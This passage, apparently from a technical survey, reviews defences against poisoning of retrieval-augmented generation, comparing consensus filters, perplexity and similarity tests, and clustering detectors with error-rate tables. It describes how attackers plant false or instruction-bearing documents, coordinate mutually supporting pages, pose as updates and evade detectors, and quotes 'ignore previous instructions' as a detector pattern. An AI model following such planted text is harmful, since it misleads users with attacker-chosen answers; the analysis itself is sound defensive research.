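|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |

A threshold of 60% separates planted from honest documents perfectly when one or two are planted. When three are planted, it flags both honest documents and none of the planted ones.

Giri and colleagues restrict their pairwise check so that a single poisoned document cannot raise the poison score of its clean neighbours. When they score the whole retrieved set, they also give less weight to documents less similar to the question. A question whose source document is clean can still trigger a warning if the retriever also returns a poisoned neighbour. The test counts this as a false alarm, although the warning is correct in that the model is about to read poisoned text.

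### The largest set without conflicts

ReliabilityRAG looks for the largest group of documents that do not contradict each other. A language model first answers the question from each document alone. If a document does not address the question, the model outputs "I don't know" and the filter sets that document aside. An NLI model then compares the remaining answers in pairs and treats a pair as contradictory if it assigns contradiction a probability of at least 0.5.

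The results form a graph in which each document is a point and a line joins every contradictory pair. The filter searches for the largest set of documents in which no two contradict each other, called a maximum independent set. If several sets tie, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents. The language model then answers the question again using only that set.

Because all the answers address the same question, the NLI model seldom compares unrelated texts, which some NLI models wrongly label as contradictory. The method requires an extra model call for each document. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, and ten documents, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

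Shen and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the best-selling smartphone in the US in 2023. The retriever returns five documents, and the attacker has planted the last two.

| Rank | Answer from this document alone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | iPhone 14 | honest |
| 2 | iPhone 14 | honest |
| 3 | iPhone | honest |
| 4 | fakePhone | planted |
| 5 | fakePhone | planted |

"iPhone" and "iPhone 14" are compatible, so no lines join documents 1, 2 and 3. Documents 4 and 5, the planted ones, also agree with each other, but each contradicts all three honest documents, which gives six lines. The largest set with no lines between its documents is {1, 2, 3}, so the filter keeps those three and drops the two planted documents.

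If the NLI model fails to detect that document 5 contradicts documents 1 and 2, the set {1, 2, 5} also has three members and no lines between them. The filter still chooses {1, 2, 3}, because document 3 ranks above document 5. But if the model also misses the contradiction between documents 3 and 5, the largest set becomes {1, 2, 3, 5}, and the filter lets a planted document through.

With a perfect NLI model, the filter keeps exactly the honest documents whenever they are more than half of the total. The honest documents form a set without conflicts, and any conflict-free set that contains a planted document can't contain an honest one, so it must be smaller.

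Shen and colleagues also prove that, even with an imperfect NLI model, the chance of selecting a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, the NLI errors are independent and both error rates are low enough. However, the permitted rate of false contradictions between honest documents also shrinks, because it must stay below $\mu/m$, where $m$ is the number of honest documents and $\mu$ is a constant below one half. With $\mu = 1/4$, the limit is about 3% for 8 honest documents and 1.6% for 16. Independence is also a strong assumption, since wording that makes the model miss a contradiction in one comparison may make it miss the contradiction in all of them.

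Their simulations of smaller sets also assume independent errors, but the results hold at higher error rates. With 5% false contradictions and 20% or 40% missed ones, planted documents almost never entered a largest set until they made up more than about 3 of 10 documents, or 7 of 20.

In one experiment, Shen and colleagues injected an instruction into one of ten documents and asked Mistral-7B 100 questions about the news. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last row, they reversed each NLI verdict with a probability of one half, which leaves the graph with no information about real contradictions.

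| System | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64 | 49 | 12 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| ReliabilityRAG, random NLI verdicts | – | 55 | 51 |

When the planted document ranks last, most of the method's improvement remains even without a working contradiction check. That improvement must come from other parts of the method, such as setting aside pages that don't address the question, preferring high-ranked documents and giving the model fewer documents to read. Using real contradictions adds 13 points when the planted document ranks first and 9 when it ranks last.

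The search examines every subset of the documents. This takes milliseconds for 20 documents, which have about a million subsets, but is impractical for 50. For larger sets, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two documents each, favouring higher-ranked documents, have the model answer from each sample, and build the graph from those 20 answers. If planted documents carry a tenth of the sampling weight, a sample contains none of them with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and the probability that at least half of the 20 samples contain none is at least 97.9%.

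In the tests, the top-ranked of 50 documents carried about a tenth of the weight. When the attacker controlled that document, it was still in the final selection for 61% of questions, compared with 12% for a planted document at rank 25 and under 1% at rank 50. Shen and colleagues point out that many of the 50 documents were irrelevant. Once the filter removes those, the planted document has a much larger share of what remains.

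Favouring high-ranked documents therefore helps only if attackers find it hard to get theirs ranked highly. Search engine developers have spent more than two decades making this difficult. In a private corpus searched by embeddings, rank measures only similarity to the question, and Zou and colleagues designed their planted texts to be similar to it.

### Consensus inside a neural network

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, look for disagreement in a neural network's internal numbers instead of in written answers. They use a separate open model, the surrogate encoder, which plays no part in answering the user. It reads the question alone and then the question with each document. Document $i$ shifts the encoder's internal state by

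$$\delta_i = h_i - h_0,$$

where $h_0$ is the state for the question alone and $h_i$ the state with the document added. RAGSentinel keeps only the dimensions that react most strongly, shortens unusually long shifts and subtracts the average shift of all the documents. The subtraction is meant to remove the topic they share, so that the remainder, $z_i$, reflects what each document claims.

The filter then finds the geometric median of these remainders, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

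$$c=\arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x-z_i\rVert.$$

For points on a line, this is the ordinary median. If three honest documents are at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and two planted ones are at 9 and 10, the mean is about 4.5, far from all five. The median is 1.2, which is among the honest documents.

RAGSentinel scores each document by how much its direction differs from those of the median and its nearest neighbours. It drops documents with high scores and keeps at most half of the retrieved set, rounded up.

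With one planted document among ten, RAGSentinel cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 38% to 3% for Llama 3.1 8B. But it discards half of the documents even when none are planted. Without an attack, Llama's accuracy fell from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA's multi-document questions. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by at most five points on any of the three.

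Quan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps only honest documents if four conditions hold. Planted documents must make up less than half of those retrieved. The honest remainders must point in similar directions without cancelling each other out. Every planted remainder must differ in direction from every honest one by a minimum margin. The resulting gap in scores must be large enough for the filter's cut-off to fall inside it.

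Requiring a margin between planted and honest documents assumes much of what a detector should establish. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that a false document need not be separated by such a margin. The condition on honest documents is also strict. Subtracting the average makes the ten remainders add up to zero, so with one planted document, the centre of the nine honest remainders is only a ninth as far from zero as the planted one. The proof requires this distance to exceed 1.25 times the widest gap between two honest remainders, so that gap must be less than about 9% of the planted remainder's length. Real search results, some of which barely address the question, are unlikely to be so uniform.

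The experiments are therefore better evidence than the certificate. With one or two planted documents among ten, attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time. With four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

### Separate answers and audited claims

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that limits a planted document's influence without trying to identify it. The model answers from each passage alone, or from small separate groups of passages, and RobustRAG combines the answers. In one version, it counts how many answers contain each keyword, keeps the frequent keywords and prompts the model with them instead of the passages. If each passage gets its own answer, a planted passage can add at most one to any keyword's count.

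This limit allows Xiang and colleagues to calculate whether any planted text could make the answer to a particular question wrong. They certified correct answers for 38% of the RealtimeQA news questions, and accuracy without an attack was 71%. The certificate covers attackers who know the defence, and unlike RAGSentinel's, it makes no assumption about how a neural network responds to false text.

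Reducing answers to keywords loses detail. When Shen and colleagues had Mistral-7B write short biographies with no attack, RobustRAG's keyword version scored 59 out of 100, against 73 for the undefended system and 74 for ReliabilityRAG.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, check individual claims instead of answers. One language-model agent reads the documents and rewrites them as short factual claims. An auditor gives each claim $c_i$ a risk score,

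$$R(c_i)=I(c_i)\,\big(1-S(c_i)\big),$$

where $I$ measures how much the answer changes without the claim and $S$ is the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects claims with a risk above 0.65. A second check decides whether the surviving claims are enough to answer the question, and the agent that writes the answer never sees the original documents.

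Cordon-MAS, a system by Yu and colleagues, keeps the documents away from the model that writes the answer, because a model can detect a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. When they told DeepSeek's chat model to look for contradictions, it endorsed the planted claim for 24% of questions, compared with 34% without the instruction. Across five datasets, Cordon-MAS reduced attack success from 27.5% to 2.1%. The samples were small, though, and on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the attack success rate was 2% in one sample and 26.5% in another.

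Cordon-MAS also refused to answer 40% of clean questions. The risk formula explains at least some of these refusals. If only one document contains the fact that answers the question, the claim has high influence and no support, just as a planted claim does. Cordon-MAS was more accurate than the undefended system on the questions it answered, so it still correctly answered about 49% of all clean questions, close to the undefended system's 53%.

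### When planted documents are the majority

Each of these methods assumes that honest documents outnumber planted ones. Suppose the attacker in the smartphone example also controls document 3, which now says "fakePhone". Documents 3, 4 and 5 agree with each other and contradict documents 1 and 2, so the largest set without conflicts is {3, 4, 5}.

ReliabilityRAG would remove both honest documents and none of the planted ones, for a recall of 0% and a false-positive rate of 100%. The model would receive only planted documents, whereas without the filter it would also have received the two honest pages at the top of the list. The preference for high ranks does not help, because it only breaks ties.

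The other methods reverse in the same way. For the median, the table reuses the invented positions on a line given above, but replaces the honest document at 1.2 with a third planted document at 8. For the claim audit, it uses an assumed influence of 0.9 for every claim.

| Method | Two of five planted | Three of five planted |
|---|---|---|
| Largest set without conflicts | keeps the three honest documents | keeps the three planted documents |
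| Geometric median | 1.2, among the honest documents | 8, among the planted documents |
| Keyword count | iPhone 3, fakePhone 2 | iPhone 2, fakePhone 3 |
| Claim risk (rejected above 0.65) | honest 0.45, planted 0.675 | honest 0.675, planted 0.45 |

The attacker may need far fewer than half of the retrieved documents because, as Xiang and colleagues note, an unpoisoned passage counts towards the majority only if it contains useful information. In Shen and colleagues' search results, on average only 26% of the documents for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word, compared with 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. That is about two or three documents in ten, so two or three planted ones could match them.

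Shen and colleagues replaced the documents that lacked the answer before testing attacks on several documents at once. With four of ten documents planted in this cleaned set, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. Ordinary search results would give both methods fewer useful honest documents. A majority rule would have favoured the attacker in Zou and colleagues' 2024 experiments, because nearly all the retrieved texts were planted.

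### Planted documents that support each other

Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent. An attacker who plants several pages can make each one confirm the others. Yu and colleagues tested this against Cordon-MAS, and 70.3% of the planted claims passed the audit. The attack succeeded against the whole system in 63.3% of cases, compared with 16.7% when the attacker used plausible claims without such support.

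They also planted five documents that agreed with each other and presented their false claim as a correction of earlier knowledge. Cordon-MAS endorsed the claim for 26% of SciFact questions, even with an added belief check. Yu and colleagues conclude that if all the sources are coordinated, nothing inside the corpus can distinguish a fabricated consensus from a real one. They recommend using outside information, such as a source's authority, a trusted knowledge base or digital signatures on documents.

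An operator could also count sources instead of documents, giving one vote to each author, website or news agency. Ten sites that reprint the same agency report would then count once. This should work well in a company's file store, where every upload has a named owner, but poorly on the open web, where one person can register ten sites.

### Honest disagreement

Documents can also contradict each other when none has been planted. On the day after OpenAI changed its chief executive, for instance, a search might have returned one article naming Murati and four older pages naming Altman. A majority rule would discard the only current article. New facts usually appear in only a minority of documents at first, so this error is most likely just after something changes.

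Attaching dates to claims helps avoid false contradictions, because "Altman led OpenAI in October" does not contradict "Murati leads OpenAI on 18 November". But a planted document can also pose as an update. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested this on 921 questions for which the retriever had found correct evidence among its top ten passages. For each question, Korn planted one passage that presented the correct answer as outdated. An ordinary RAG system running GPT-5-mini gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly without the attack. Honest passages far outnumbered the planted one, although not all of them addressed the question, so outnumbering a planted passage gives little protection if the model is free to follow it anyway.

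Korn also tested a debate system, in which a separate agent argues from each document. It appeared to detect contradictions more often than the other systems, but fewer than half of the detections an automatic judge recorded were real. Even without planted text, the system gave no answer to 41.4% of questions. Korn's version differed from the original design, which may account for part of this.

An ambiguous question can have two correct answers. If a user asks for the population of New York, one page may give the city's, about 8.8 million, and another the state's, about 20 million. A contradiction graph keeps whichever answer more pages support. It would also hide the minority view on contested matters, such as the health effects of moderate drinking. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a system could look for several large sets of pages, each free of internal contradictions,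 then summarize each view or ask the user what they meant. In the smartphone example, that could mean showing the user the planted answer beside the genuine one.

Published tests of these consensus methods are a poor measure of how often the methods would discard honest minority views, because most of the questions have one accepted answer. Benchmarks of conflicting sources are better suited to this. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) introduced CONFLICTS, a human-annotated benchmark for search-based systems. According to Korn, earlier research found that telling a model the type of conflict can raise accuracy by about 24 percentage points. A filter could also use the type of conflict to decide what to do before it deletes anything. It could compare dates when a fact may have changed, ask the user when the question is ambiguous, and look for outside evidence when neither explains the conflict.

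## Finding traces of poisoning in the text and its embedding

A text written so that the retriever picks it and the model repeats it can contain traces unrelated to whether it is true. The wording may be odd, the text may be unusually close to the question, or several planted texts may resemble each other more than ordinary ones do. Detectors that look for these traces don't need trusted evidence or a majority of unpoisoned documents, and most take little compute. But each trace comes from a particular way of writing planted text, so an attacker who writes differently may not leave it.

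### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text word by word and gives each word $w_i$ a probability based on the words before it. For a text of $n$ words,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Fluent text has a lower perplexity than gibberish.

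Perplexity filters were a response to attacks in which a program swaps words until a model reacts as the attacker wants, which often produces gibberish. In the planted texts of 2024, however, a language model wrote the false passage, and the part that attracts the retriever can be the question itself, in ordinary English. When Zou and colleagues tried to separate planted from clean texts by perplexity, catching most of the planted ones also meant flagging a large share of the clean ones. The filter did slightly better on texts whose opening they had optimized against a known retriever. They name cl100k_base as the model used to calculate perplexity, but it is a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear how they obtained their values.

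They conclude that planted texts do not have statistically higher perplexity than clean ones. This could mean that perplexity carries no information, in which case the ROC-AUC would be near 0.5, or that planted texts tend to have lower perplexity. A ROC-AUC of 0.25 would mean that, ignoring ties, the planted text has the lower perplexity in 75% of pairs of one planted and one clean text, so a detector that flagged low perplexity instead would score 0.75. Likewise, 0.12 would become 0.88, which is a strong signal.

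Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, tested a whole-text perplexity filter against an attacker who knows the retriever.

| Question set | Planted texts flagged | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59% | 70% |
| MS-MARCO | 58% | 40% |
| HotpotQA | 41% | 70% |

On two of the three datasets, the filter flagged a larger share of the clean texts than of the planted ones. On HotpotQA, it flagged 70% of the clean texts and 41% of the planted ones, so reversing its verdicts would have worked better. The false-positive rates are puzzling because the same filter flagged only about 20% of clean texts when nothing was planted, and a text's perplexity does not depend on what else is in the corpus. Either the threshold or the selection of clean texts must have changed.

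Reversing the rule to flag smooth text is not a safe fix, because whether planted text is smoother than the rest depends on the corpus. In the Cornell test, planted text from a language model was smoother than the Reddit comments, but it may not be smoother than an edited encyclopedia. The reversed rule would also flag honest pages that people wrote with AI help, and an attacker could probably evade it by adding a few spelling mistakes.

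### Similarity to the question

The simplest measure of how close a document is to the question is the share of the question's words that it contains. If the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", a text that opens by repeating it contains all six words. Detectors can also compare embeddings, which catches matches in meaning as well as wording.

A good legitimate document is also close to the question. For example, a help page that uses the question as its heading contains the same six words. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a filter that used only embedding similarity missed 31% of planted texts on Natural Questions, 50% on HotpotQA and 80% on MS-MARCO, and it flagged between 5% and 14% of the clean texts. An attacker can also leave the question out, since the false passage alone was often enough in the 2024 experiments.

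A related defence rewrites the user's question before searching, so that a copy of the question pasted into a poisoned document no longer matches it word for word. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each question in five ways. The attack success rate fell only to 87% on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS-MARCO. The effect is small because embeddings represent meaning, so the original question and its rewritten version have similar embeddings.

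### A wider search and split texts

Cheng and colleagues' detector, RAGuard, retrieves 15 texts instead of 5. If the attacker has planted five, at least ten of the 15 are clean. Retrieving more texts does not reliably stop the attack by itself. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50, it still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. RAGuard therefore filters the 15 texts and passes on the five highest-ranked ones that remain.

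It splits each text $R$ into two halves and computes $f$, the logarithm of the perplexity, for each half. It then takes the difference between the halves and the higher of the two values:

$$PD(R)=f(R^{\text{pre}})-f(R^{\text{post}}),\qquad PM(R)=\max\big(f(R^{\text{pre}}),f(R^{\text{post}})\big).$$

An attacker who optimizes the opening of a text against the retriever may produce a clumsy first half followed by a fluent second half. Suppose clean texts have $f$ between 3 and 4. A planted text whose halves score 4.9 and 2.1 averages about 3.5, so it passes a filter that scores the whole text. But the halves differ by 2.8, and the first is above the normal range.

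The third test measures the text's similarity to the question. RAGuard sets all its thresholds from 1,000 texts drawn at random from the corpus. It flags a text if the difference falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of the sample, or if either of the other two values falls in the top 2.5%.

Cheng and colleagues report miss rates of 4% on Natural Questions, 8% on MS-MARCO and 6% on HotpotQA, with false-positive rates of 3%, 4% and 10%. When they replaced the two halves with the whole text, the miss rates rose to 19%, 42% and 26%.

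These results do not fit the rule as described. About 67,000 of the 2.7 million texts in Natural Questions should exceed a similarity threshold set at the top 2.5% of random texts. The 15 texts retrieved as closest to the question would almost certainly be among them, so the filter would remove all 15.

The results for the separate tests are also inconsistent with those for the full method. On MS-MARCO, the perplexity tests alone caught 65.0% of planted texts and the similarity test alone caught 20.2%. Together they could catch at most 85.2%, but the reported figure is 92.4%. On Natural Questions, the similarity test alone flagged 4.7% of clean texts, while the full method, which should flag at least those texts, flagged 2.8%. The experiments must have used different thresholds or a different rule, so the low error rates need independent confirmation.

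### Instruction-like phrases

A detector can search documents for a list of suspicious phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", as Giri and colleagues' detector does. The search is fast and the list is easy to inspect, but this method misses new wording and flags honest articles that quote a listed phrase. Trained classifiers are meant to recognize instructions in any wording.

*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such classifiers, Meta's PromptGuard and the research system DataSentinel, on six document collections. The table gives average rates. The direct instructions come from five kinds of prompt injection, and the false statements come from the 2024 attack, carried out by an attacker who does not know the retriever.

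| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Direct instructions missed | False statements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 0–0.1% | 35.6% |
| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 19–70% | 98.4% |

DataSentinel misses almost all the false statements because they contain no instruction for it to find. It also misses many direct instructions, so the high recall that Zou and colleagues cite from earlier studies does not hold for every detector and kind of document.

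PromptGuard seems to do better on false statements, but partly because it flags so many documents. On HotpotQA, it caught every planted statement but also flagged 58% of the clean documents. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed 99.8% of the planted ones. The exception is SciFact, where it caught 43% of the false statements and flagged only 0.3% of the clean documents.

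### The words that matter most to the retriever

Perplexity averages over all the words in a text, so a few strange words can have little effect on it when the rest are ordinary. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) test only the words that contribute most to the document's retrieval.

Gradient-based masked token probability (GMTP) uses gradients to measure how much the retriever's similarity score would change if a word's representation changed slightly. It hides the words with the greatest effect and uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps, to estimate how likely each original word is. Words in unpoisoned text usually suit their context. For example, "executive" is easy to predict in "the company's chief ___ resigned". A word that an optimizer inserted to raise the similarity score may have a probability close to zero.

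Kim and colleagues report that GMTP removes over 90% of poisoned content while keeping relevant documents. The method computes gradients, which requires the retriever's weights, and an operator who buys embeddings through an API does not have them. It should also be weaker against a planted text that opens with the plain question, because a word that strongly affects retrieval can still be easy to guess from context, as "CEO" is in "Who is the ___ of OpenAI?"

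### Distance from the centre of the set

A detector can examine where each document lies in embedding space instead of how it is worded. An obvious test is to average the embeddings of the retrieved documents and flag the documents farthest from that average. This test assumes that planted documents are outliers.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports average distances between documents, which can be used to check this assumption. On HotpotQA, the average distance was 0.65 between two honest documents, 0.74 between a planted and an honest one, and 0.35 between two planted ones. On MS-MARCO, the averages were 0.68, 0.60 and 0.38, in the same order. The table shows how far planted and honest documents would be from the centre of a set of ten if every pair were exactly the average distance apart for its kind.

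| Question set | Planted documents | Honest document to centre | Planted document to centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 of 10 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| MS-MARCO | 1 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| MS-MARCO | 5 of 10 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The planted document is the outlier only in the top row of the table. When there are five planted documents, they shift the centre towards themselves. On MS-MARCO, even a single planted document is closer to the centre than the honest ones, probably because it keeps to the question and the other search results are less focused. The table shows average distances, so some honest pages would be farther out than it suggests. An outlier test would often discard honest pages that are only loosely related to the question.

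### Groups of near-copies

Clustering detectors instead flag documents that are too close together, whereas consensus methods rely on the largest group that agrees. Clustering can therefore work even when most of the retrieved documents are planted, but it can also wrongly flag legitimate documents because they agree.

Planted documents resemble each other because the attacker usually has one language model write several passages with the same false answer to the same question. They are rarely exact copies, and when Zou and colleagues removed character-for-character duplicates, the attack success rate did not change. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, found that the embeddings of planted passages on MS-MARCO had an average cosine similarity of 0.976, compared with 0.309 for clean passages, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

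**TrustRAG** (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups around their averages, and always sets that number to two. Since k-means returns two groups even when no texts have been planted, TrustRAG also checks whether the texts in a group share their wording.

TrustRAG measures the overlap between documents with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI" and "Tim Cook became the chief executive of OpenAI in 2023" share seven words in order. That is 7/8 of the shorter sentence and 7/10 of the longer one, which combine to a score of 0.78. Pairs of planted documents tend to score high, and a planted document paired with a clean one scores low, so TrustRAG keeps groups that contain both kinds. A second stage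 uses a language model to check the remaining documents for conflicts.

TrustRAG catches most poisoned texts but also removes many clean ones. Cheng and colleagues measured miss rates of 2% to 8% and false-positive rates of 55% to 69% across the three question sets. With no attack, TrustRAG still flagged 21% to 47% of the clean texts. Cheng and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, but Jin and colleagues found a similar problem. In their tests without an attack, TrustRAG lowered the share of questions for which the system retrieved at least one relevant document from 52% to 39% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 60% on HotpotQA.

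**RAGDefender**, a system by Kim, Lee and Koo, first estimates how many passages are planted and then decides which ones. For questions that a single passage can answer, it divides the passages into two clusters and finds the five most important terms in the set. If more than half of the passages contain most of these terms, the estimate, $N$, is the size of the larger cluster; otherwise, it is the size of the smaller one. For questions that need several passages, $N$ is the number of passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the norm for the set.

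It then takes the most similar pairs, as many as $N$ passages can form among themselves and always at least one. Each passage gets the score

$$f_i=\sum_{j}\operatorname{sgn}(s_{ij})\,s_{ij}^2,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of passages $i$ and $j$, and the sum covers only the selected pairs that include passage $i$. RAGDefender removes the $N$ passages with the highest scores.

Suppose two of five passages are planted and have a similarity of 0.97 to each other, while no other pair exceeds 0.60. If RAGDefender correctly estimates that two passages are planted, it selects only that pair. Each planted passage then scores $0.97^2 \approx 0.94$ and the others score 0, so the filter removes both planted passages.

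In a test with 20 planted and 5 clean passages per question, RAGDefender caught 94% of the planted ones, or 18.8 on average. It removed 21.4 passages in all, so it also removed about 2.6 of the 5 clean ones. Only one of the five contained the answer, so losing half of them is less serious than it sounds if that one survives. Kim and colleagues report that, with nothing planted, RAGDefender correctly identified the passage containing the answer for 97% of Natural Questions queries. It runs on an ordinary processor in under a second.

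**GuardRAG**, by Jiao and colleagues, retrieves ten documents instead of five, drops near-duplicates and clusters the rest using a threshold based on the distances between them. In one example, the question is what a football federation voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Five planted documents give the answer as "World's Best Defender" instead of "World's Best Goalkeeper". Each planted document is between 0.32 and 0.36 from its nearest neighbour, while the other five are between 0.61 and 0.95 from theirs. GuardRAG finds the largest gap in the sorted distances, from 0.362 to 0.611, and uses its midpoint, 0.486, as the threshold. The planted documents then form one cluster and the rest stay separate.

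GuardRAG scores every cluster $C$ of at least three documents by

$$S=\cos(\mathbf q,\boldsymbol\mu)\cdot\log(|C|+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $\mathbf q$ is the question's embedding, $\boldsymbol\mu$ the cluster's centre, $\sigma$ the average distance from that centre and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A large, compact cluster close to the question scores highest, and GuardRAG removes it. Against an attacker who does not know the retriever, it removed 100% of planted documents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 95% on MS-MARCO, along with 3% to 10% of the clean ones.

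Clean documents can also form such a cluster. For a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, the retriever returned five planted documents, four clean ones and a page of apartment listings. The largest gap gave a threshold of 0.697, which put the first nine documents in one cluster. GuardRAG removed all nine and left only the apartment listings.

GuardRAG is meant to prevent such merging by forming no clusters when the threshold exceeds a cap of 0.702. Jiao and colleagues set this cap at 80% of the average distance between honest documents, which they put at 0.877. Their later measurements give an average of about 0.67, which would lower the cap to about 0.54. With the lower cap, GuardRAG would have kept the four honest documents, but also the five planted ones.

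Clean sets are a harder test for GuardRAG than poisoned ones. It removes at most one cluster per question, so a planted cluster can be removed in place of an honest one. With no attack, GuardRAG removed 11% of the documents. When Jiao and colleagues added honest paraphrases of correct passages, it removed 36%, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. News sites that rewrite the same agency report would create the same problem.

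### Why a single planted document escapes

Defenses based on clustering can miss a lone planted document because they compare documents with each other, and a lone one has no near-copy. In the RAGDefender example, suppose only one passage is planted and the clustering correctly puts it in its own group. RAGDefender then estimates that one passage is planted, but it still needs a pair to examine. It selects the most similar pair, which now consists of two legitimate passages with a similarity of 0.60. They tie with a score of 0.36, and RAGDefender removes one of them and keeps the planted passage.

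GuardRAG ignores clusters of fewer than three documents, so it can remove one or two planted documents only if they cluster with clean ones. Zhou and colleagues designed TrustRAG's clustering stage to leave a lone document for the second stage. With one planted document and Mistral-Nemo-12B as the model, the attack success rate on HotpotQA was 68% without a defense and 54% with the clustering stage alone. On MS-MARCO, the rates were 43% and 44%.

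Planting one document instead of five lowers the attacker's success rate. Zou and colleagues grouped their results by how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. With one, the attack succeeded on 48% of Natural Questions, 54% of HotpotQA and 44% of MS-MARCO questions. With two, it succeeded on 64% to 76%, and with five on nearly all. Clustering can therefore force an attacker to accept a lower success rate, but a rate of about one in two is still a serious threat.

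### Searching the whole corpus before anyone asks

CleanBase looks for near-copies across the entire corpus before users ask any questions. It links each document to the ten others with the most similar embeddings. It then calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities on these links and keeps only the links above

$$\tau=\mu+2.5\,\sigma.$$

For example, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08, only links above 0.90 would remain. CleanBase then flags every group of at least three documents that are all linked to each other. Without this second step, it flagged more than 99% of clean documents.

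Jin and colleagues planted five documents per question. When the attacker did not know the retriever, CleanBase missed 5.7% of them on average across the six collections and flagged 1.9% of clean documents. When the attacker optimized each document against the retriever, CleanBase missed 34.2%, because optimizing them separately makes them less alike. An attacker who deliberately spread the documents apart raised the miss rate to 96%. One or two planted documents cannot form a group of three on their own, so CleanBase cannot catch them unless they link to other documents.

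CleanBase's detection rate depends as much on the embedding model as on the attack. On Natural Questions, it missed 9.6% of planted documents with one model and 92.6% with another, so operators should test CleanBase with their embedding model on planted examples before relying on it.

With a false-positive rate of 1.8% on Natural Questions, CleanBase would flag about 48,000 of the 2.7 million clean documents and about 450 of the 500 planted ones, a precision below 1%. This is too low for a security team trying to find the planted documents, but it may be acceptable for cleaning a corpus full of repeated information. After CleanBase removed the flagged documents, the system still retrieved 48.4% of the relevant documents for ordinary questions, the same as before. However, a hospital that keeps several versions of one guideline might lose all of them at once.

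CleanBase took one minute to check a collection of about 58,000 financial documents, while PromptGuard took 13 minutes and DataSentinel took more than ten hours. Like any check made before indexing, CleanBase cannot protect a system that searches the live web.

### Reported error rates

The table lists the reported rates. Ranges cover several question sets or collections. Cheng and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the retriever, while the results for PromptGuard, DataSentinel, GuardRAG and CleanBase are for an attacker who does not. The false-positive rates for PromptGuard, DataSentinel and CleanBase are shares of the whole corpus or a sample of it, most of which is unrelated to the attacked questions. The other available false-positive rates are shares of the retrieved texts.

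| Method | Input | Model access needed | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text perplexity | each text | word probabilities from a language model | 41–59% | 40–70% | Cheng and colleagues: three question sets, five planted per question |
| Similarity to the question | question and text | embedding model | 31–80% | 5–14% | as above |
| RAGuard | question, 15 retrieved texts, corpus sample | word probabilities and embedding model | 4–8% | 3–10% | as above |
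| TrustRAG | retrieved texts | embedding model, plus a language model for the second stage | 2–8% | 55–69% | as above |
| PromptGuard | each text | its own classifier | 36% | 28% | Jin and colleagues: average of six collections, false statements |
| DataSentinel | each text | its own language model | 98% | 0.4% | as above |
| GMTP | question and text | retriever's weights and a masked language model | under 10% | – | several datasets and attacks |
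| RAGDefender | retrieved texts | embedding model | 6% | about 52% | Natural Questions, 20 planted and 5 clean passages |
| GuardRAG | question and ten retrieved texts | embedding model | 0–5% | 3–10% | three question sets, five planted per question |
| CleanBase | whole corpus | embedding model | 0–13% | 0.1–4% | six collections, five planted per question |

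## Reading the generating model's reaction to a document

A lone planted document has no near-copies that would expose it, and its text may be as fluent as that of the documents around it. But if it changes the answer, it must have affected the model that wrote it. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) build a detector on this idea in *Through the Stealth Lens*. They argue that if one of ten retrieved passages controls the answer, it must influence the model more than the other nine do. Anyone with access to the model's internals can try to measure that influence.

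### Measuring attention per passage

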